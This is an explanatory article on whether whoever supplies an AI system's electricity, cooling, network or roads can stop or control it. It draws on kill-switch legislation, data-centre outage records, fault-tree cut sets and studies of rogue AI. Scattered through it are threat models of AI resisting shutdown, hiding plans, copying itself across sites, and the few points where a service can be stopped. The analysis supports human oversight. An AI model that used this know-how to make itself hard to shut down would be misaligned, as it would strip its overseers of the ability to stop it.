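# Does control of an AI system's power, water, roads or internet access amount to control over the system?

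## What does it mean to say that whoever supplies an AI system controls it?

AI systems run on computers that need electricity and cooling and exchange data over a network. The large systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude run in data centres, buildings full of specialised computers, which usually buy their power, cooling water and network connections from outside firms. A system that drives a car or flies a drone also needs a road or airspace. Many people find this dependence reassuring because they conclude that whoever provides the electricity, water, roads or internet access can turn the system off and therefore controls it.

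A similar idea has entered politics. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group Control AI, as writing that the UK is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on threats arising on its soil. This is a weaker claim than that whoever supplies an AI system controls it, because Miotti says the UK needs to be able to pull the plug to be sovereign, but not that being able to do so is enough for control.

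### The argument in steps

Let B stand for any supplier of something the system needs, such as a power company, a water utility, a network provider, a cloud company that rents out computers, or a road authority. The argument is as follows.

1. The AI system cannot run without a certain supply.
2. B can withdraw that supply.
3. So B can stop the system.
4. So B controls the system.

There is a small error in moving from the first step to the second, because a system that needs electricity does not necessarily need B's electricity. The relevant measure is dependence, the degree to which the system needs something B provides and cannot get it elsewhere. A data centre with its own generators, for example, depends on the grid less than its electricity bill suggests. Step 3 therefore holds only to the extent that the system depends on B, which engineers can at least check site by site.

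An engineer cannot check step 4, because the problem is what "control" means. The word has at least three senses. The *power to stop* is the ability to make a system cease operating, whether or not one can influence what it does while it runs. The *power to direct* is the ability to determine what a running system does. *Control in law* is a relation that a legal rule calls control and that carries rights, duties or liability under that rule.

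If "controls" in step 4 means only "can stop", then step 4 repeats step 3. If it means "can direct", step 4 does not follow from step 3. A power company can stop a newspaper from being printed by cutting off the printing works, but it plays no part in writing the front page.

Suppose a running system could do any one of 1,000 things in the next hour. Someone with the power to direct it can choose which. If B can only switch the supply on or off, it can allow all 1,000 or none, but it can't choose the one it would like. Some supplies can be cut off in part. A network provider, for example, can block one address and leave the rest of the internet open, so B may be able to rule out some actions while permitting others. B might also threaten to cut the supply unless it gets its way. But a threat works only if someone can hear it and would rather give in, and steps 1 to 3 include neither condition.

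The inference from supplying a system to controlling it in law fails for a different reason. Legal tests of control differ between areas of law, and a supplier might meet one test but not another. A court could weigh B's ability to open a circuit breaker as evidence, but how much it counts would depend on the legal rule being applied.

### The parts of an AI system and what each one needs

An AI system has several parts, often held by different parties. Cutting off a supply such as power or internet access can disable one part without affecting another.

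The weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Training takes an enormous amount of computing, but the finished weights are a file. The file survives a loss of power, and anyone with access to it can copy it.

A model's weights produce no answers or actions until someone loads them onto processors and feeds them input. The result is a running copy, and a popular model has many of them at once. Electricity and cooling keep these copies running. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that serving a model to users takes far less computing than training it. The sites that could run a given system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

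The operator is the company or person that runs the system and holds its accounts, credentials and software. It is often, but not always, the developer that trained the model. Colgan and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for its own business and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The developer keeps no operational control over the adapted system. The developer, the firm, the owner of the building and the power company that serves it all contribute to the system, but only the firm has ever set it a task.

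Agents are AI systems that take actions through tools such as code, browsers and outside services, with limited human involvement. The software around the model supplies these tools, so Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment. The same model may answer single questions in one setting and plan and act over a long task in another, where the software gives it tools and memory. An agent therefore needs things that a simple chatbot can do without, such as passwords, accounts with outside services and network access to those services.

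| Part | What it needs | Who can withdraw it | What a cut leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage | Whoever holds each copy | Every copy held elsewhere |
| Running copies | Processors, electricity, cooling | Operator, cloud company, data centre | The weights, and running copies at other sites |
| Data centre | Electricity, cooling (often with water), network lines | Power company, water utility, network providers | The stored files, and any backup power on site |
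| Operator | Computers, accounts, legal permission to operate | Cloud company, the state | The operator's own software and copies of the weights |
| An agent's tools | Credentials, outside accounts, network access | Operator, outside services, network providers | Messages already sent, code already running elsewhere |
| A vehicle or drone | Battery or fuel, a road or airspace | Operator, fuel or charging company, road or aviation authority | A moving machine with energy still on board |

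The suppliers in the table differ in how precisely they can act. Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses to an out-of-control system. First, the developer or deployer monitors it. Second, the developer or cloud provider disconnects it from the network and revokes its credentials, and third, the developer shuts down the model. Fourth, the data centre operator shuts down the facility, and fifth, the authorities compel network carriers to disconnect it. Cutting the site off from the electrical grid comes last because it is the least precise and costliest measure.

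Of these suppliers, the power company has the least selective way to stop an AI system. A cloud provider can disable one agent by revoking one credential, while a utility that disconnects a building also stops any hospital records or payroll software running there.

### How the question reached governments

When the UK Foreign Office invited Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI risk, to discuss the technology, one of the officials' main questions was whether they could simply unplug a system that became too dangerous. There is a well-known technical argument that a system pursuing a goal may have reason to resist shutdown. Sourbut mostly left it aside and talked about mechanics. He described six properties that make a system hard to unplug:

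- Rapidity: the system gains power or influence faster than people can react.
- Imperceptibility: nobody notices its growing power, or its harmful ends, until late.
- Robustness: it has spare parts and backups, so no single failure brings it down.
- Dependence: other things that people value rest on it, so stopping it does damage and gives somebody a reason to object.
- Defence: weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection can deter or defeat an attempt to stop it.
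- Expansionism: it copies itself or grows, often slowly at first and then very fast.

Here people depend on the system, the reverse of the supplier argument. Sourbut expected this dependence to cause trouble first, and thought that emotional attachment to AI systems might protect them as much as economic need would. A system needs only enough of any one of the six properties.

His list is an argument against step 3. Each of the six properties explains why someone who can withdraw a supply may still fail to stop the system, or may not dare to try. Step 4 is a separate question, because a supplier could overcome all six and still have no say over what the system does while it runs.

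Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown.

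According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require the company that operates an AI system to be able to refuse new requests, restrict users, block suspicious accounts, reduce computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the model down entirely. The company would carry out any order itself, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. A company that can disable one capability and leave the others running has a modest power to direct what the system does, which a power company lacks. The government would have control in a different sense, because it would hold the legal right to give orders while the company kept the means of carrying them out.

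In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed controls closer to the physical supply. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, published as UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow ministers to gain powers to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of the AI systems in them, during an emergency that poses a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular exercises. But shutting down a data centre might not stop an AI system, which the amendment defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs or influence an environment. The same model can do that from a building in another country.

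The government made much the same point in September, when it rejected a similar proposal from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), adding that blocking models at home would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere. In TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a domestic switch would do little to protect a country from superintelligent systems built in the United States. This is a sound objection to relying on a national switch alone, but a weaker one to having a switch at all, because a dangerous system running only in a British data centre would still stop if that data centre were shut down.

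### When cutting the supply works

Sienicki and Sienicki, whose paper examines how AI-related failures might grow into catastrophes, grant that switching a system off is often a practical and effective safeguard. But they find that the simple argument for it assumes that people will notice the danger in time, that the danger sits in parts they can reach, and that stopping those parts won't create a greater hazard than leaving them on.

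Sourbut's properties correspond fairly well to these conditions. Rapidity and imperceptibility can make the first condition harder to meet. Robustness and expansionism can make the second harder, because they increase the number of parts that someone has to find. Dependence can make the third harder, and defence can prevent either of the last two from being met.

The third condition is easy to underrate because it can fail while every switch still works. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps its legal authority and physical access but finds them increasingly hard to use because it has no workable substitute for the system. Shared equipment makes this worse. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software firm ThoughtSpot says that large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services together, so shutting everything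 down to stop one agent would halt much of the business. He works for a vendor and presents no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

The supplier must also be willing to cut the supply. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue. It also argues that a smarter-than-human system would hide its plans until copies were running elsewhere, in which case neither of the first two conditions would hold. That second claim is a prediction about future systems, and it gives no reason to doubt that a less capable system in a known building can be switched off.

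Even successfully cutting off an AI system's supply may solve only part of the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If an agent has already placed an order or passed faulty instructions to another company's software, the order and instructions remain after the agent's servers shut down.

But where all three conditions hold, the argument is right as far as step 3, and they may well hold for many present-day systems. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that nearly all current AIs run in third-party data centres, where disconnecting the users or closing the site will shut them off. Software on a customer's own device is harder to stop, because the command has to reach the device and the customer may have tampered with it.

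Mondaq also describes a real shutdown. In 2026 the US government used an export control order to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Anthropic could reach the models, nobody had to discover a hidden danger first, and access ended. British users lost the service without warning, so whether the third condition held depends on whose harm one counts. The order was also meant to let Americans keep their access, but Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart, so it disabled the models for everyone.

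## What happens when an AI system's electricity, cooling water or network is cut?

Engineers design most large data centres to keep running for a while after they lose an outside supply. Step 3 of the supplier argument claims that a supplier can stop the AI systems inside, and whether it can depends on how long the data centre lasts. This section uses the example of an imaginary site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) in all, about as much as 80,000 American homes, and loses its electricity, cooling and network in turn.

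### The first minutes without grid power

Computers crash if their power fails for even a fraction of a second, so data centres put an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, between the grid and the machines. It is usually a bank of batteries that takes over the moment the grid voltage drops. The batteries only need to carry the load through a brief disturbance or, in a full blackout, until a backup generator starts, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, whose momentum keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

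The batteries at one of Google's London data centres last about five minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). Running the 100 MW site for five minutes would take about 8.3 megawatt-hours of stored energy. In that time, an automatic controller has to detect the power loss, start the diesel generators, synchronise them and connect them to the building.

On 20 October 2026 the London controller did not send the start signal to the generators. The site normally has two feeds from the grid, A and B, but staff had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs. At 06:53 an underground cable fault outside the building cut feed A. The controller's sensors were on the grid side of the open breaker, where feed B was still live, so the control logic registered a healthy supply and left the generators off. Staff tried to switch the load remotely, but the same logic blocked them. By 07:00 the batteries were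 empty and the data halls had lost power. Staff then connected a standby grid supply, and the halls had power again at 08:20.

Losing grid power stopped this site in seven minutes, but only because repair work and a badly configured controller had removed the other protections. TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* describes another outage, which lasted six hours and ten minutes in Columbus, Ohio, in March 2025, when the backup batteries failed after the grid supply did. Anyone relying on a grid cut to stop an AI system quickly would need a fault like one of these.

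Backup equipment often works as intended, even on a large scale. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in an area of Virginia with many data centres. Automatic controls kept trying to reconnect the line, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds, but the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres switched to backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid, fifteen times the draw of the imaginary site.

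NERC found that the whole reduction came from data centres, whose own controls had moved them to backup power. No utility had disconnected anyone. Some of those controls count disturbances, and typically transfer a site after three within a minute and keep it on backup until someone switches it back by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third voltage drop, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

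A larger case followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took one power line out of service. Data centres with a combined demand of about 3,800 MW switched to on-site backup, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several neighbouring states. The first disconnections raised the grid's voltage, which triggered a second wave. Federal regulators have ordered new reliability standards for data centres, and PJM expects rules in 2027 on staying connected through brief disturbances. Data centres would still have their backup equipment for a real blackout under such rules.

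A power company that deliberately opened the breaker to one of these sites would set off much the same sequence. If it cut off many sites at once, it would also have to protect its other customers. According to Power Magazine, a sudden loss of demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage, and operators have to switch equipment out of service to lower the voltage. Cutting off a single 100 MW site would cause a much smaller disturbance.

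### Hours of fuel, and sites that generate their own power

Once the generators start, the fuel supply limits how long they can run. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of it into electricity, so each litre yields about 4 kilowatt-hours. At 100 MW, the site would burn about 25,000 litres an hour. This is an estimate, and the actual figure would depend on the site's engines.

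Tanks holding 600,000 litres would therefore last a day. After that, the site would need a large road tanker roughly every hour and a half. The site hardly depends on the power company during the first day, but by the second it depends heavily on a fuel supplier and passable roads. The owner can delay this dependence by buying bigger tanks.

To stop the site sooner, someone would have to keep the generators from running. The power company can't turn them off, but the site's owner can, and a government could order the owner to do so. Texas has a law on disconnecting large electricity users in an emergency, but a disconnected site can keep computing if its generators work.

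Some data centres generate their main supply on site, for example with gas turbines, and may have no grid connection for an electric utility to cut. A gas-powered site still depends on a pipeline, and gas is harder to store in quantity than diesel. If the site has no other reserve, the gas company could stop it faster than a power company could stop a site with full diesel tanks. A site running on solar panels and batteries would not need a fuel supplier, but to average 100 MW through the year, a solar plant in a sunny place would need something like eight square kilometres of land.

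### Where the cooling water goes

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so the 100 MW site has to remove heat at a rate of about 100 MW.

Dense AI computers mostly use direct-to-chip cooling, which *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) describes as the industry standard for them. Coolant flows through a metal plate mounted on each processor and carries the heat away. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, estimate that the parts under these plates give off 70% to 80% of a server's heat. Moving air can remove the rest.

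This coolant circulates in a closed loop, so it needs little topping up. In a typical design, it passes its heat to a second loop of water, which carries the heat towards the outside. The site's water use depends mainly on how the heat is released there.

A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating some of its water, which absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours per litre evaporated. If the 100 MW site got rid of all its heat this way, it would lose about 150,000 litres an hour, enough to empty an Olympic swimming pool in 17 hours. It would draw somewhat more from the mains, because towers also flush out water to stop minerals from building up.

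A dry cooler works much like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over pipes, and no water evaporates. Warm coolant makes this easier because it loses heat to the air more readily. With colder coolant, the site needs chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. According to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), data centres increasingly supply water at 18°C to 25°C to reduce the power their chillers use. The chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia said in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin processors could use coolant at 45°C, according to longform.social. At that temperature, dry coolers can provide the cooling without chillers.

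A water utility has considerable power to stop a site that uses cooling towers, once any water stored there runs out. It has very little power to stop a site that uses dry coolers. If more operators adopt warm coolant, fewer AI systems will depend on a water utility.

### How soon the chips shut down

A site can have plenty of water and still overheat if the pumps or chillers stop. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) explains that when batteries back up the computers but not the cooling, a power failure stops the cooling at once while the computers keep producing heat. Wild's firm, the engineering consultancy Cundall, simulated a site with no backup power for its cooling and no tank of chilled water, and temperatures passed the industry's recommended limits within seconds. Backup power for pumps and fans helped somewhat, but a tank of chilled water helped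 most.

The benefit of a tank is easy to calculate:

time = mass of water × heat capacity × permitted temperature rise ÷ heating power

Warming a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules. A million-litre tank could therefore absorb the 100 MW site's heat for 42 seconds per degree of warming, or seven minutes if the water could safely warm by ten degrees. That may be long enough to start the generators and then the chillers.

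This works only while the pumps keep the water moving. If they stop, the little coolant inside each plate has to absorb all the heat of the chip beneath it. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says a high-power chip can then reach its limit in under a second, and Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) gives a margin of seconds for dense AI systems. Both companies sell equipment to prevent such failures, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but their figures are plausible because there is so little coolant. Operators typically connect the pumping units to the UPS, according to the Uptime Institute (2026), which makes a complete stop less likely.

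An overheating chip usually slows down before it shuts off. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) reports that one older Nvidia chip, the V100, begins to slow at about 85°C, and that AI chips in air-cooled halls normally run at 50°C to 72°C. If slowing down doesn't help, protective systems turn the equipment off.

A cooling failure shut down computers in Microsoft's West US 2 cloud region on 29 May 2026, even though backup power worked. According to the company's preliminary account in Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026), lightning cut the grid supply to several data centres and the generators took over, but some of the cooling equipment faulted and locked itself out. As the halls warmed up, automatic systems shut computers down to prevent damage. The cooling equipment then needed several restart attempts. Wild mentions a similar difficulty in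 Sydney, where the returning water was so warm that chillers tripped again within minutes of restarting.

In July, a three-millisecond voltage dip led to a cooling failure at a Dutch data centre that Google uses. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) traces the failure to a controller that went offline during the dip. The chillers still had electricity, but the pumps that move water through them did not restart, and construction work had made the spare system unavailable. The hall reached 44°C about two hours after the dip. Staff restored the water flow by switching the pumps to manual.

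The cooling failure with the widest effects stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CME runs its trading platform from a data centre near Chicago that belongs to CyrusOne. TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure* quotes CyrusOne's statement that a chiller plant failure affected several cooling units on 27 November 2025. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* reports that the company later said staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded and the temperature rose.

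The first problems at CME's data center appeared about 12 hours before the outage, according to a confidential analysis reported in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME's landlord, CyrusOne, restarted some chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling, according to Fortune (2025), but trading in oil, gold and many other contracts still stopped for more than ten hours. CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to use it because its information suggested the outage would be short, a person familiar with the matter said in Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). CyrusOne's failure stopped trading, but CME's decision also affected how long the stoppage lasted.

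| Cooling failure | From first fault to shutdown | From shutdown to recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, West US 2, May 2026 | 26 minutes | 7 hours 20 minutes for about 95% of affected virtual machines | Microsoft Azure |
| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | 68 minutes for six storage clusters | 6 hours 23 minutes for all six | Google Cloud |
| CME, Illinois, November 2025 | About 12 hours | More than 10 hours | Bloomberg and Insurance Journal |

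These times are far longer than the seconds the vendors cite, probably because part of the cooling kept working or the air and water in the halls absorbed heat for a while. A hall full of liquid-cooled AI chips would probably have less time. Davis and Bizo write that after cooling fails, computers usually go down much sooner if they are cooled by liquid rather than air.

Stopping the coolant could therefore shut down an AI system faster than cutting the grid supply would. But the pumps are inside the building, and only the site's owner and staff can switch them off. A water company can close only the mains valve. All three of these failures began with equipment or procedures on site, or with the electricity supply.

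### Computers without a network

If only the network is cut, the computers keep running because they still have electricity and cooling. A training run can continue if its data and processors are all in one building. A chatbot can't receive questions from outside users or send them answers. An agent may still do part of its task, such as writing code and testing it on the same machine, but it can't send an email or place an order. If its software stores failed requests and retries them, the cut only delays those actions until the connection returns.

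Ordinary faults can have similar effects. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) discusses a networking failure of about five hours in Microsoft's West US region, which followed an attempt to repair an optical device. Microsoft Azure reports another case, beginning on 30 September, in which some of the gateways that link customers to its cloud could not fetch their settings from a central service. In cases like these, customers can lose access to the computers they rent even though the computers still work.

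Cutting an AI system's network connection may also put it out of its operator's reach. Operators usually manage these systems from somewhere else, so a command to pause an agent or change its instructions must travel over a network. During the Dutch cooling failure, Google's engineers could remotely shut down only the machines they could still reach, and a technician later had to go to the site to restart the servers that provide remote access. A network provider that cut every line to a misbehaving system would stop it from acting on the outside world, but could leave it running with nobody able to direct it. The operator could prepare by keeping a separate emergency line or writing software that halts when it loses contact.

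Someone could slow a network connection instead of cutting it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss limiting the outside bandwidth of a group of AI chips so that they can still serve text but cannot efficiently join a training run spread over several sites.

Training a language model across several sites can require far more network traffic than serving it to users. Language models produce text in fragments called tokens, and a million tokens of English come to about four megabytes. A link that carries four megabytes a second, slower than many home connections, could therefore serve 20,000 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. Training across sites can require the sites to repeatedly exchange updates as large as the model. For a model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each, one update is 200 gigabytes,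 which the same link would need about 14 hours to send.

A low-bandwidth link is therefore a promising way to stop a site from helping to train a large new model, but a poor way to stop a text-based agent that already runs there. The limit on training may also weaken with advances in distributed training, which Scher and Thiergart count among the main difficulties for verification.

A model that runs entirely on a laptop needs no network connection to produce an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, has about 7 billion weights, or 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits in the memory of many personal computers. It works with the internet switched off, although web search and other outside tools would fail. During a power cut, a laptop can run it until the battery runs down. The largest models need far more memory than a laptop has, so a network provider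 has more control over access to them.

Local equipment can also be safer when people depend on a warning. In November 2026 an outage of Microsoft's email service disabled an alarm at a German hotel that reported high chlorine levels in the sauna area by email. Fifteen guests suffered chlorine gas poisoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft 365 outage leads to chlorine gas poisoning of 15 hotel guests*. A siren wired directly to the sensor would not have needed the email service. Microsoft blamed server problems, as Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports, but a network cut would also have blocked the emails. Sienicki and Sienicki have this kind of harm in mind when they warn that stopping a system may be more dangerous than leaving it on.

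### A stopped system is still on disk

When the power fails, a processor loses the contents of its working memory, which ends the running copy of the model and any calculation under way. The weights are still on disk, but they have to be loaded again to restart the model. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* puts one stage of the restart, the warm-up on the processors, at about 31 seconds for Llama 2 7B on eight V100 chips. Larger models can take longer.

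An interrupted training run also loses some work. Developers save its progress at intervals in files called checkpoints, and the run can resume from the last one. If they save a checkpoint every hour, a power cut erases at most about an hour of training. An agent can resume in much the same way if its software saves the task's history to disk.

Abrupt power loss can still damage files that a computer is writing. After the London outage, Google's engineers waited for storage devices to recover before letting customers back in, which protected the data. Power had returned to the halls at 08:20, but it was 13:08 before 99.5% of the virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent, were working. Google Cloud says all work running on Dataflow, its data-processing service, recovered without any loss.

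Microsoft's engineers ran into the same bottleneck in May. About half of the affected virtual machines were running 15 minutes after the temperature returned to normal, but storage checks delayed other services for about 14 hours. A system can therefore stay down long after the failure that stopped it is fixed, but the result is a delay in restoring the same system.

Some of that restart is automatic. In London, scheduling software began assigning jobs to machines again 20 minutes after the halls regained power. Someone who cuts the electricity to stop a dangerous AI system therefore also has to prevent people and scheduling software from restarting it when the power returns.

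To delete the system, someone has to erase or destroy every copy of its weights, which a power company cannot do by opening a breaker. An accident could destroy the copies in one building. In Paris in April 2023, for instance, water from a leaking cooling pipe entered a battery room and led to a fire, according to Google Cloud. But an operator that keeps another copy elsewhere can load the same model onto undamaged computers.

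## How many supplies must be cut before an AI system stops?

Stopping one data centre may not stop the AI system running in it. Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Finding out who can stop such a service requires working out which combinations of failures would bring it down. Engineers who study accidents in nuclear and chemical plants have a standard method for this.

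### Cut sets

In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an event, such as an explosion or a shutdown, and trace its causes back to failures of individual components. A cut set is a set of components whose joint failure makes the event happen. Vatn's (2011) *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* calls a cut set minimal if it can't be reduced without ceasing to be a cut set. *Minimal Cut Set Approach*, an entry in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety glossary, also includes human failures in cut sets. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a minimal cut set with only one member a single point of failure.

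The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* analyzes a tank that bursts if its pump runs for too long. The tank has five minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just sufficient to burst it. Two are single failures, a defect in the tank and a relay that sticks and leaves the pump running. The other three are pairs, each of which includes a failure of the pressure switch. The handbook puts the relay's chance of failure at 3 in 100,000 and the most likely pair's at 1 in 100 million. The relay accounts for 86% of the risk, and the three pairs together account for less than 0.1%.

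Cut sets with few members usually matter far more than those with many, so the handbook advises designers to eliminate any with only one. Someone who wants to be able to switch off an AI system has the opposite aim. A kill switch is a deliberately installed single point of failure, and a well-run service will have few others.

### A service that can run at any of three sites

Suppose an AI service can run at any one of three sites. Each site buys electricity from a different power company and has its own generators. All three sites use the same operator account, and every running copy of the model must renew its credentials through that account each hour or shut down.

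Let G1, G2 and G3 stand for the failure of each grid connection, D1, D2 and D3 for the failure of each site's generators, and K for the loss of the shared account. Then:

service stops = K or (G1 and D1 and G2 and D2 and G3 and D3)

This gives two minimal cut sets. One contains only the shared account. The other contains all six sources of electricity, because any one of them can keep the service running. A power company that opens its breaker makes only one of the six cuts, and all three power companies acting together would make three.

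The operator can stop the whole service alone by closing the account. If one cloud company rents out all three sites, it can also stop the whole service alone, by suspending the account without asking the operator. The supplier argument therefore holds for this company but not for the power companies, even though the service needs electricity as much as it needs an account.

The three building owners can stop the service by acting together, which the three power companies can't do. Each owner can shut its own site, for example by turning off the coolant pumps. Adding the owners' three switches to the formula produces seven more minimal cut sets, the smallest of which contains only those three switches.

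Keeping the service running is much easier than stopping it. It runs as long as it has the account and one working source of electricity at one site. There are six such pairs, each of which engineers call a path set. Protecting any one of them is enough to keep the service running, so someone who wants to stop it through its electricity has to break all six.

### What the sites have in common

Separate sites often depend on something in common, which reduces the number of cuts needed. If all three buy from the same power company, that company can make three of the six cuts by itself, but it can't stop the service alone because the generators remain.

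The *Fault Tree Handbook* describes a similar case, in which a motor runs too long if one relay and three timers all fail. If the timers are identical, a single design defect could disable all three at once, so two failures could be enough instead of four.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that each site's grid connection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being down, and that each site's generators have a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If all these failures are independent, the chance that all three sites are dark is 1 in a million billion. If the sites share one grid, it rises to 1 in a billion. If the generators also share a controller, and only its faults can keep them from starting, it rises to 1 in 100,000. Even then, an account system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing would be a likelier cause of a shutdown than a loss of power at all three sites.

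These calculations apply to accidents. Someone stopping the service deliberately doesn't have to wait for all six components to fail at once, but does need access to them or the cooperation of people who have it. A government that could give orders to all three landlords could stop the service with three orders, or with one order to the operator.

The number of supplies that must be cut also depends on how soon the system must stop, because generators can keep it running until their fuel runs out. If all three sites share a power company and a fuel supplier, those two firms can together stop the service once the generators' tanks are empty.

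| Arrangement | Fewest cuts that stop the service through electricity | Who can stop it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three grids, three sets of generators | 6 | Operator |
| One grid, three sets of generators | 4 | Operator |
| One grid, one fuel supplier, empty tanks | 2 | Operator |
| Three grids, all sites rented from one cloud company | 6 | Operator or cloud company |
| Three grids, plus a second company running its own copy at a fourth site with its own grid and generators | 8 to stop both | Nobody, if both must stop |

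### Copies that other people hold

In the last row of the table, the operator can still stop its own service by cutting one supply, but the same model keeps running in somebody else's building. Whether the operator can stop "the system" depends on whether that means the service or the model.

A second copy of a model may be legitimate, as in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case of a developer that licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, or it may run on stolen weights. If ten companies each run their own copy, and each can stop it with one credential, stopping the model everywhere takes ten cuts by ten different parties. A thief is unlikely to cooperate, so stopping a stolen copy means finding the computers it runs on.

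Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any number of people can hold copies, and taking down the download page doesn't remove them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which surveys what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI work, concludes that such proliferation could make it impossible to control a model. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI. Most of the remedies they list have to come before publication. They see no technical obstacle to limiting the release of risky models, but they judge that two defences meant to work after release lack even working prototypes: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

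Published weights still need a computer to run on, and few of the people who download the largest models own equipment that can run them. There are far fewer places to run these models than there are copies of them, so a government that knew where the big computers were could cut off most of the running copies without finding the files. The government's advantage shrinks as developers make smaller models more capable.

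In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres. They doubt that it is feasible at all to shut down a system that has spread widely over personal computers. They suggest further research into switching off parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyber weapons on a very large scale.

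Someone would first have to locate the system's copies. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a system through its internet address or identifying it by the text it produces, but add that tracking may be effectively impossible. They have more practical ideas for slowing the spread. Cloud companies, banks and online job markets could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for a runaway system to rent computers or earn money. Governments could also gather AI computing into a few registered data centres, so that fewer supplies would have to be cut and the locations would be known.

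This matters most if an AI system can copy itself without permission. Researchers have seen models do so in controlled tests, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a system spreading its weights across the internet and keeping them running against its operator's wishes.

### Three last resorts against a system that has spread

The fullest public study of what a government could do in that situation is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation that advises on security policy. Vermeer assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent catastrophic danger. He examines three responses that the United States might carry out quickly and without other countries' agreement: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools that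 fight the rogue system.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that induces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which can put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long and could destroy small electronic parts. Anyone using the weapon against an AI would hope to destroy the computers it runs on, or at least the equipment that supplies them.

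A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field from an electromagnetic pulse about tenfold, and large computing facilities may well be built this way. Many devices also contain protection against static electricity, which would help shield them from a pulse, though it is hard to predict how much. Vermeer thinks there may be no way to learn what a pulse would do without setting one off.

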